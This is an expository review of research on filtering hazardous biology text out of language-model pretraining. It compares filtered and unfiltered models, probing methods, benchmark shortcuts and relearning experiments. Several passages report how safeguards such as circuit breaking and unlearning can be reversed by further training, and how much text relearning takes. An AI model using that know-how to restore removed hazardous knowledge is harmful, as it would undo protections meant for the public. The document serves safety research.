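# Internal comparison of language models pretrained with and without hazardous-data filtering

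## What would it mean for a model to hold no trace of removed knowledge?

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure in which a developer removes documents on a hazardous subject, such as biological threats, from a language model's training text before training. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous procedure should be unable to reveal it, even if someone questions it cleverly or tampers with it later. Several large developers have said publicly that they filter for harmful content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The researchers therefore trained their own filtered models.

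A model that fails questions on a subject may still contain some knowledge of it, and finding out requires looking inside the model. The neighbouring science stays in the training text, and a model that has learned it might be able to infer some of what was removed, or learn it from very little additional text.

### From documents to activations

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Software cuts the documents in the corpus, such as web pages and scientific papers, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. No particular weight holds a particular document. This is central to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which argues that one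 can delete a record from a training set, where it is still a separate item, but that nobody can cleanly find and delete the same record in a trained model.

A trained model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of activations, typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Activations change with every word, while the weights stay the same across texts, so a researcher who examines activations sees only what a particular text has elicited from the model.

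Much research on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this linear representation hypothesis as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for an input $x$, each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. To measure a concept, one projects the activations onto its direction. For a direction to count as a feature in their sense, it must predict when the concept is present, and changing it must also change what the model does. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all concepts work like this and the weak version that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong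 one, including concepts that occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions. A search for directions can therefore miss things.

### Four states of one fact

Suppose we invent a bird, the ash-backed reedling, that nests only in abandoned termite mounds. A model can have four different relations to this fact.

*Present and usable.* The model read about the reedling during pretraining, and when someone asks where it nests, it answers correctly.

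Knowledge is *present but suppressed* when the model read the same pages but later training taught it to refuse or to produce nonsense on the subject. The weights still contain the fact, and the sign of this is that it comes back without anyone supplying it. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. After some further training on general text unrelated to biological threats, the protected models quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, which that text could not have taught them.

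*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for how this can happen. It divides the model into a backbone, which computes the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce the information about it in the output almost to zero. But the information in the activations has a positive lower bound that depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder cannot reduce that information to zero. The argument is weaker for methods that thoroughly rewrite the backbone.

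A model can also fail to state a fact it knows when nobody has suppressed that fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 facts and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. In 9% of the questions, the models never produced the right answer, but a classifier applied to their activations ranked it above every wrong answer. Failure to produce an answer, even in 1,000 attempts, is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know it.

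*Absent with a latent precursor.* Suppose that the developer filtered out every page about the reedling before training, but the corpus still describes the treeless plain where it lives and its close relatives, which all nest in termite mounds. A model could work out the right answer from these descriptions without ever having read it. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still end up with a model that can draw something very like him. Retraining without the offending data, which specialists often call the gold standard of removal, directly affects only information that someone can identify in the data. It gives no guarantee about patterns that the model pieces together from the rest.

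A precursor can also take a weaker form. The model cannot give the reedling's nesting place, but it can learn it from a single sentence on the subject because it already has all the surrounding knowledge. The difference matters for safety because somebody must still supply the removed text to this model, while a model that can infer the missing fact needs no outside help.

Say the removed fact is that a certain bird nests in termite mounds. The fact is *absent without a precursor* if nothing the model has learned makes a termite mound a likelier nest site than a reed bed, and if teaching it the fact takes as much text as teaching it any arbitrary fact about a bird.

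Taken literally, this last state is probably out of reach, because any model that reads English has learned that birds build nests and that nests are in places, which already helps. "No precursor" therefore has to mean no more help than a general education provides, and the boundary between the two absent states is a matter of degree. That boundary also probably falls within most subjects. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are hard to guess and can't be inferred from related knowledge, such as who married whom or which label released a record. A technical subject contains some arbitrary facts like these and others that follow from general principles, and one filter could leave a precursor for the facts that follow from principles and none for the arbitrary ones.

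### Recognising a subject, understanding it, knowing its facts

People who ask whether a model "knows about" a removed subject tend to run three things together.

Domain recognition is the ability to tell that a text belongs to the subject. A model could sort pages about reedlings from pages about cars without knowing any facts about reedlings. General concepts, such as what a nest is or why a bird on a treeless plain might use a mound, come from the neighbouring science. Specific facts, such as reedlings' use of termite mounds, are what the filter was meant to remove.

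A filtered model can easily keep recognition and concepts while lacking the facts. Recognition can survive because filters let isolated mentions through. The keyword stage that O'Brien and colleagues used passed any document with fewer than two blocklisted terms, so a travel diary that mentioned the reedling once would have stayed in the corpus. A few hundred such diaries might well teach a model that the reedling is a bird of the plains. Developers usually want the model to keep the concepts. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the knowledge they were trying to remove, because they thought a useful model should retain that biology.

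An open-book test described in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the models, found that the filtered model lacked facts from the removed domain but that its ability to use them was largely intact. EleutherAI had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in that domain. The questions tested proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous knowledge but relatively harmless in itself. The filtered model scored near chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it.

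The second half of that result supports only limited conclusions. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could pass through ordinary reading comprehension with hardly any knowledge of biology. The small remaining gap is just as hard to interpret, because EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with information in the provided text.

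The practical danger in looking inside a filtered model is mistaking recognition of a topic for knowledge about it. If a researcher finds a direction that activates on every text about reedlings, that direction may encode only that a text is about these birds. The researcher would then have learned very little about whether the model knows about termite mounds.

### What a pair of models can show

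Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to predict where various birds nest. In a model pretrained without pages about reedlings and their close relatives, the probe is 70% accurate on those birds, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter may have missed some pages, the model may have inferred the answer from similar birds, or the probe may have learned the pattern from its own training examples. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right from this model alone, because nobody knows how accurate the probe would have been if the pages had stayed in.

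An unfiltered model supplies that missing figure if it has the same architecture and training budget and differs only in its data. EleutherAI says that its models were identical except for the data, and that this permits causal claims about filtering. Barez and colleagues likewise regard controlled changes to the training data as the strongest evidence on how data shapes capabilities. Such experiments are rare at realistic scale because each one requires another expensive pretraining run. The survey's notable example is the *Deep Ignorance* models.

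If the probe scores 95% on the unfiltered model and 70% on the filtered one, the removed pages account for the 25-point difference, and the filtered model's 20 points above chance have some other source. If it scores 70% on both, the pages added nothing that this probe can detect. The most informative outcome would be 95% on the unfiltered model and 50% on the filtered one. The first score would show that the probe works on this kind of fact, so its failure on the filtered model would be some evidence that the knowledge is absent. Without the unfiltered model, a score of 50% might only mean that the probe was bad.

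Probe results are harder to interpret without a matched model that differs only in filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a probe performed 77% better on a biology model with filtered training data than on a general-purpose language model, and concludes that harmful knowledge had probably survived the filtering. But those two models differ in nearly every way, and a biology model might well do better because it has learned more biology.

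Comparing a matched pair of models shows only the combined effect of everything the filter removed. The stricter of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless, and the filtered models then saw some of the remaining text more than once to fill the training budget. If a concept is weaker in the filtered model, the loss of harmless text may be the reason. Separately trained networks can also represent the same concept along different directions, so researchers can't simply take a direction from one model and look for it in the other.

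### "Not found" depends on the instrument

Gekhman and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of knowledge. They take a question $q$, collect every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and count how often a scoring method $S$ puts the correct one higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big)$$

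Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the ranking is right and 0 otherwise. Perfect knowledge gives a value of 1, and random scoring gives about one half. The definition measures a model's knowledge only relative to $S$. An external method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal method may use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues did this by training a linear classifier on about 2,000 other questions, so that it could not learn the tested facts during training.

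The internal method found more knowledge in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. A researcher with access to only the word probabilities would have underestimated how much knowledge the weights contained. The internal method used a linear classifier, and a better way of reading activations might find still more.

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Low accuracy from a probe may mean that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple to read it, and they list "not encoded, because the probe failed" among the inappropriate uses of the method. The same caution applies to feature dictionaries, which break activations into a large set of candidate concepts. A feature that seems to be missing from one model may exist there in a form that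 the dictionary did not capture.

A more powerful method may find knowledge that a weaker one misses, but it can also appear to find knowledge the model lacks, because a sufficiently complex mapping can extract a pattern of interest even from a network with random weights. The most we can responsibly say about a filtered model is that a stated method finds the fact in the unfiltered model but not in the filtered one.

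### The open question

O'Brien and colleagues list the question "What does ignorance look like, mechanistically?" as future work. Their experiments tested what the models answer, including after further training and when the activations were deliberately disturbed. They observed that little research had examined the neural mechanisms behind deep as opposed to shallow ignorance, and they released the models partly so that others could study those mechanisms. EleutherAI also invites this work in its post and names model diffing, the comparison of two models' internal features, as one approach.

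Shallow ignorance, in their sense, is close to the case in the reedling example where knowledge is present but suppressed. They hope filtering produces deep ignorance, a term that covers two different kinds of model, one that could still work out where the reedling nests and one that has no information to work it out from.

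## Which filtered and unfiltered models can be compared, and how well are they matched?

Comparing the internals of a matched pair requires the weights of both models, which the *Deep Ignorance* suite provides. EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute released the suite in August 2025 and revised their paper on it in February 2026. Other groups have trained matched pairs, but outsiders can rarely examine them.

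### What the suite contains

Every model in the suite has 6.9 billion parameters, 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. All the models split text into tokens the same way, so a researcher can feed the same sentence to two of them and compare their activations token by token.

Training began with 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. Another 50 billion tokens followed in annealing, a late stage of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality and specialised text. Half of the annealing text came from new DCLM pages and almost a quarter from scientific papers. Most of the rest was instruction-following exercises and Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues used a larger share of science than the mixture they used as a template, because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on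 WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. The comparison could not show the effect of filtering if the unfiltered model had learned nothing about the removed domain.

The unfiltered model was still fairly weak on hazardous biology. It answered 53% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored 72%. Anyone who compares the unfiltered model's internals with those of a filtered model is therefore looking for traces of rather patchy knowledge.

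The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* and the table in the paper list the same 18 models. Ten differ only in their training text and in whether they went through annealing. Six others also have circuit breaking, and three of those six have latent adversarial training as well, which trains a model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. The researchers trained the last two partly on false biology documents they had generated.

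The suite also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. EleutherAI lists 101 for each model that stops after the first stage and 11 for each annealed model. If they are evenly spaced, they are about 5 billion tokens apart, close enough to see roughly when an internal difference between two models first appears. The models with circuit breaking have no intermediate checkpoints.

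The model names can be misleading. In the main text of the paper, "Weak Filter" means a model trained with the strong filter in the first stage and the weak filter only in annealing. The suite also contains `e2e-weak-filter`, which had the weak filter throughout. The paper's table marks `e2e-weak-filter` as a model used in the main experiments, but the text links to the model trained with both filters. Researchers comparing an internal measurement with a published test score should check which model produced the score.

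### How the filter works

The filter started from 24,453 scientific papers on the removed domain, which the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. O'Brien and colleagues set some aside for testing and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the rest. In a second pass, the same model checked whether each term related to biological risk. The researchers also counted how often each term occurred in these papers and in a collection of general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the removed domain. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

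Software then searched every training document for these terms and flagged those containing two or more. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% of those in annealing. The strong filter discards every flagged document.

The weak filter passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small language model. The classifier's 198,184 training examples included papers on the removed domain, papers on ordinary biology and general web text. Because web pages seldom read like journal articles, the researchers had another model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, magazine-style articles and exams. The classifier scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1 and discards the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. Even at this very cautious threshold, it discards only 4.96% of the annealing documents, about half as many as the blocklist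 alone. An "extra weak" version with a threshold of 0.5 discards 0.94% of the first-stage documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

In the filtered models' training data, the removed text was mostly replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million first-stage documents. If these were of average length, the model was trained on roughly 42 billion tokens a second time. For annealing with the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues instead added documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

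### What else the filter removed

The models look very well matched in architecture, token budget and training settings. Their training data are less well matched, because the filters also removed a great deal of text outside the target domain.

The strong filter discards any document that contains at least two terms from its blocklist. A random sample of 100 of these terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the filter must have discarded a lot of ordinary medicine and immunology. In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents that belonged to the removed domain. But when the test set included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to that domain.

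O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much of the removed text was harmless in the real training data, where labelling enough documents would have been very hard. In the first stage, the extra-weak filter removed about one ninth as many documents as the strong filter. If the extra-weak filter's classifier is roughly accurate, most of what the strong filter removed in that stage was probably harmless.

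The classifier also makes mistakes. A random sample of the annealing documents that the weak filter removed included a news report on oil prices, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues note that non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common false positive.

If the concept of a pandemic is weaker in the filtered model, the cause might be the missing virology papers or thousands of missing news reports about lockdowns and cancelled matches. The researchers published their filtering code but withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution, which makes it harder to trace the difference to particular documents.

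### The controls that are missing

A network starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs on the same text with different seeds usually produce models that behave alike but differ internally. A second unfiltered model with a new seed would help show how much of the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model comes from the filter. Neither the paper's table nor the model card lists one. The only seed given in the paper, 42, is for the classifier.

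A second unfiltered run is needed to estimate how much of the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model is due to the filter. Suppose a researcher finds 300 features in the unfiltered model that have no counterpart in the filtered one. If two unfiltered runs would differ by 20 features, the filter probably accounts for most of the 300. If they would differ by 290, the filter has had almost no effect that this method can detect.

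The variation does not appear to be trivial. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and it is unrelated to biology. The unfiltered model scored 47.1%, the model with the strong filter throughout scored 47.3%, and the model with the strong filter in the first stage and the weak filter in annealing scored 54.1%. The different annealing text may have caused the seven-point difference, or it may have been chance. The test itself may be unstable, since another table in the paper gives the unfiltered model 51.9%.

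The difference between the strongly filtered and weakly filtered runs gives a rough estimate of how much two runs differ for reasons other than knowledge of the removed domain. Both runs lack most of that domain, so knowledge of it should account for little of the difference. The estimate is probably too high, because the runs also saw different amounts of harmless biology. There is only one unfiltered run, so an oddity in it would look like an effect of filtering in every comparison with a filtered run.

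The suite also has no control model trained on data from which the researchers removed an equal amount of harmless text. Two versions of this control would be useful because each would rule out a different explanation.

One version would remove 8.42% of the documents at random and repeat some of the rest, to show the effect of less varied text and repetition alone. A partial second pass through the data probably has little effect, but no such model exists to test this.

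The other version would remove the same quantity of harmless biology and medicine, and its absence is more serious. Suppose a feature for some piece of cell biology disappears from the filtered model. Without this control, a researcher can conclude that the filter removed the feature, but not that the feature depended on the hazardous documents, because losing ordinary biology papers might have been enough to remove it. The missing control also affects the search for a latent precursor. If a filtered model has a poor grasp of the neighbouring science, the cause may be the imprecise blocklist, and a more precise filter might leave a much stronger precursor behind.

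Comparing filters of different strengths helps a little in identifying the cause of an internal difference. The extra-weak filter removes so little text that repetition and the loss of harmless biology should hardly matter. If a difference already appears in the extra-weak model and barely grows with the strong filter, the most likely cause is the removal of the documents the classifier was surest about. If the difference appears only with the strong filter, the loss of harmless biology is a plausible cause, but so is the removal of hazardous text that the extra-weak filter lets through.

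### Models that probably share a first stage

Directions are easier to match across two models if both are copies of one network up to a late point in training. The ten models without extra treatment include some that fit this description:

| First-stage filter | Stopped before annealing | Filters used in annealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | None |
| Extra weak | Yes | Extra weak |
| Weak | Yes | Weak; strong |
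| Strong | Yes | Weak; strong |

The suite has one first-stage model for each filter, weak and strong, and the paper describes each as the checkpoint before annealing. Each first-stage model has two corresponding annealed models, which were almost certainly trained from the same pretrained model. O'Brien and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but anyone can test it by comparing the weights in the earliest annealing checkpoints with those of the first-stage model.

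Both models in such a pair start from the same network, trained on the first 500 billion tokens. A direction that represents "virus" in one model should therefore represent something very similar in the other, and a probe trained on one has a fair chance of working on the other. A researcher can also subtract one model's activations from the other's and examine the difference. With two independent runs, the researcher must first work out which directions correspond, and a mistake in matching them can look like a missing concept. The paired models can still drift apart during annealing, which raises the learning rate again and runs for almost 12,000 steps.

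Neither pair includes an unfiltered model. The two models in each pair differ in whether their annealing text included documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, most of which should be harmless. Comparing them therefore reveals little about hazardous knowledge, but it does show what happens inside a model when it loses ordinary biology text late in training. This is part of what the missing control on harmless text would have shown.

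One more training run could anneal the unfiltered first-stage model on filtered text, producing a model to compare with the existing unfiltered model to study the removed domain. A full run took about 15,600 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, so annealing alone should take about 1,400. Both models would already have seen the removed domain in the first-stage web pages, so the comparison could show only what the annealing documents added.

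### Other filtered models

Anthropic handled the volume of data differently. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of examples. This avoids repeating text, but the filtered model sees some documents that its counterpart never saw. The researchers describe the models' size only as "medium".

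Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained a series of models on educational web pages. Some of their filters remove single tokens, and others remove whole documents. Their largest model has about a quarter as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

The models with the most carefully graded filtering are protein language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2 models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They used five model sizes and trained every model for the same number of steps and tokens. Their filters are nested. The widest removes all viral proteins and their close relatives, which make up 4.8% of the entries, and the narrowest removes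 only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11%. Because the filters remove so little, differences between the models can hardly be due to the volume of data. At the largest size, though, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters. They also used a single seed for each model, which they list as a limitation, and withheld the weights to avoid aiding misuse.

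Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, has public weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

| Models | What the filter removed | Size | Unfiltered counterpart? | Can outsiders inspect the weights? |
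|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium"; no parameter count | Yes | No release announced |
| Medical models | Medical tokens or documents | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Yes | Unclear; there is a code repository |
| ESM-2 protein models | Viral proteins, in nested sets | 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Yes, at every size | No |
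| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Up to 40 billion parameters | No | Yes |

O'Brien and colleagues also ran experiments on a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful material. That filter was meant to change how the model responds more than which facts it knows, so the pair is of little use for studying missing knowledge. For hazardous science, the *Deep Ignorance* models are the only option for researchers who want to examine the internals of both a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, and they include only one unfiltered training run.

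## What do the models' answers and further training show about retained knowledge?

Researchers have mostly studied filtered models by asking them questions and training them further on the removed domain, rather than by examining their internals. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models do no better than guessing on one test of proxy knowledge and clearly better than guessing on another. Any account of their internals has to explain both scores.

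### A test that models can pass without reading the question

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the full WMDP-Bio test, which has 1,273 questions with four answer choices each. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%. The model trained with the strong filter throughout scored 39.9%, and the model trained with the strong filter in the first stage and the weak filter in annealing scored 41.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so at face value, the filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

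But anyone can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, which requires no biology and beats both filtered models. The researchers also gave three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the answers, without the questions. They still picked the right answer between 50% and 55% of the time.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two corrected sets. For the robust multiple-choice set, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. If the three models had guessed independently, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions.

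The other set is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four answers together and so can't compare their lengths or eliminate options. Software pairs the question with each answer in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusted for its length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The researchers removed 197 questions that make no sense without the list of answers, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

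| First-stage filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% |

With 1,076 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.3 points, so all four filtered models' cloze scores are consistent with guessing. Their multiple-choice scores are 9 to 12 points above guessing, which is far too much to be luck.

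The filtered models perform about as well as the unfiltered model on four general benchmarks, with averages from 55.5% to 57.9% against 56.1%. They are also no less familiar with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 general multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points.

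### Why the two scores disagree

The robust set probably still contains shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three larger models had guessed the answer without seeing the question, so questions that only one or two of them guessed stayed in. According to the published totals, Llama 3.3 guessed about 696 of the 1,273 answers this way. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves about 291 correct answers out of 868, or roughly 33.5%. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored 34% to 37%.

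The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2, so not every model can exploit what is left. Llama 3.3 is ten times the size of the filtered models and probably knows much more biology, which may help it spot the one true statement among four. Still, its score shows that a model could get about 34% on this set without connecting the answer to the question.

If the filtered models instead had a weaker version of the unfiltered model's knowledge, their cloze scores should be higher. The unfiltered model scores 18 points above guessing on the robust multiple-choice set and 11 points above guessing on the cloze test. A filtered model with half of that knowledge should score about 34% on the multiple-choice set, as the best-filtered one does, and about 31% on the cloze test. The highest cloze score among the four filtered models is 26.8%.

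This reasoning assumes that the two tests are about equally sensitive to knowledge, which is doubtful. Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, scores nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice set, but both score about 36% on the cloze test. Either Gemma is much better at taking tests or the cloze format misses knowledge that multiple choice detects. A chance-level cloze score is good evidence that a model has little firm knowledge of the removed domain, but the model could still have some partial knowledge.

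Rathi and Radford found that their filtered medical models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, and cloze scoring gave similar results. This suggests that filtered models' above-chance scores on WMDP-Bio are partly due to that particular test, although the medical models are also much smaller, which could explain the difference.

Rathi and Radford also had their models answer consumer health questions in their own words instead of choosing from options. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers of the models with token filtering as at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. Document filtering, which *Deep Ignorance* used, reduced correctness less. The filtered models could produce medical words when the question contained them, but almost always misused them. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Both terms belong to medicine,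 so the filtered models seem to recognize the domain but retain few of its facts.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

For the paired models Anthropic described in August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose a small language model they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The researchers had no real labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used synthetic ones written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On these, the chosen classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier catches, and 1 is perfect. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better, at 0.96. But when the researchers added it as a second check, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's harmful knowledge, and the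 model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly. A classifier's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to what the trained model will know, and the researchers suspect this is because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

With the chosen classifier alone, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction. The calculation first subtracts the 25% that guessing would give:

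$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's raw accuracy was 2.9 points lower than the unfiltered model's. It lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing and kept the rest. If the stated uncertainties are standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44% of that advantage.

The filtered model showed no significant drop on school and college chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering helping at some classifier thresholds and hurting at others.

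The two models' accuracies are not enough to conclude that two thirds of the hazardous knowledge survived. That figure depends on the baseline, the score a model with no relevant knowledge would get, which can't be determined from the accuracies. Chen and colleagues used 25%. If shortcuts alone added 5 points to both models' scores, the baseline would be 30%. The unfiltered model's advantage would then be 3.7 points and the filtered model's 0.8, a 78% reduction.

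The *Deep Ignorance* results depend heavily on the choice of test. By the same formula, the filtered models kept 50% to 65% of the unfiltered model's advantage on the robust multiple-choice set, but at most 16% on the cloze test.

### Relearning as a measurement

Tests of a finished model can miss knowledge that it has but can't express. Relearning tests can help find it. Researchers train each model further on text from the removed domain, test it at intervals, and record how much text it needs to reach a given score. If the knowledge is present but suppressed, a little training should restore it. A model that never had the knowledge should need more training, because it has to learn it for the first time.

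O'Brien and colleagues further trained their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers on the removed domain. The text probably contained many of the answers to WMDP-Bio, which has questions drawn from the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that all the models improved, but that the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training.

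The researchers claim that filtered models are resistant to further training, not that they are robust, and don't expect a filtered model to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. They say 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and it is under 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. Someone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding the text would be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

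A different measure gives a far less reassuring result. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained language models of up to about one billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Filtered models of every size needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

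A novel's worth of text is too little to replace a fifth of a pretraining corpus, so the filtered models can't have relearned the missing medicine from it. Style is probably part of the explanation, because the measure averages over every token in a paper, and much of a paper is ordinary words in conventional academic phrasing. A model trained on web pages can learn those conventions quickly, and the unfiltered model used as the target had received no such extra training. The filtered models may also have drawn on the biology they still knew, which would then have served as a precursor. The token count doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

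Rathi and Radford's relearning results have the same ambiguity. They compared filtered models with an unfiltered model to which they had applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed only about 1.5 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, even though it had never seen most of the medical documents and the RMU model had learned from them before its knowledge was suppressed. When Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens and hid them completely, the filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model.

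The learning curves differed more clearly in shape. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text and then improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. One would expect such a sudden improvement if the RMU model had retained the knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller advantage for token filtering over document filtering, a factor of at most 2.2. Their models were smaller and they filtered different amounts of text, so the size of the effect is still quite uncertain. In protein language models, Maiwald and colleagues report that a relatively small amount of further training can reverse the effects of filtering.

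Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding active suppression to filtering. They periodically trained the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At about one billion parameters, that model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Suppression may have destroyed a head start that the filtered model still had, or created a new obstacle to learning. Glarou and Jaggi suggest examining the models' representations to find out whether such models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organise it.

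### What slow relearning leaves open

The *Deep Ignorance* models relearned slowly, which is good evidence that they did not have much suppressed knowledge. If the answers were already in the weights, training on 305 million tokens of closely related papers should have been more than enough to bring them out, as happened with circuit breaking. The filtered models also did not improve with further training on general text.

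A precursor is harder to rule out, because it would speed up learning, and the experiment didn't measure how fast the model would have learned without it. Suppose a suppressed model needs 1 million tokens to reach some score, the filtered model needs 400 million, and a model that also lacks all the neighbouring biology needs 2 billion. The filtered model is 400 times slower than the suppressed one, but knowing the neighbouring biology still reduces the tokens it needs by 80%, which only a comparison with the third model would show.

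Researchers could estimate the saving with fewer resources by teaching a filtered model two sets of facts that are new to it: real facts from a harmless removed subject, and invented facts of the same form that nothing in its training makes more likely. If the model learned the real facts faster, it would have some kind of head start on them. In the reedling example, if knowledge of related birds helps the model, it should learn the bird's real nest site, termite mounds, faster than an arbitrary false one.

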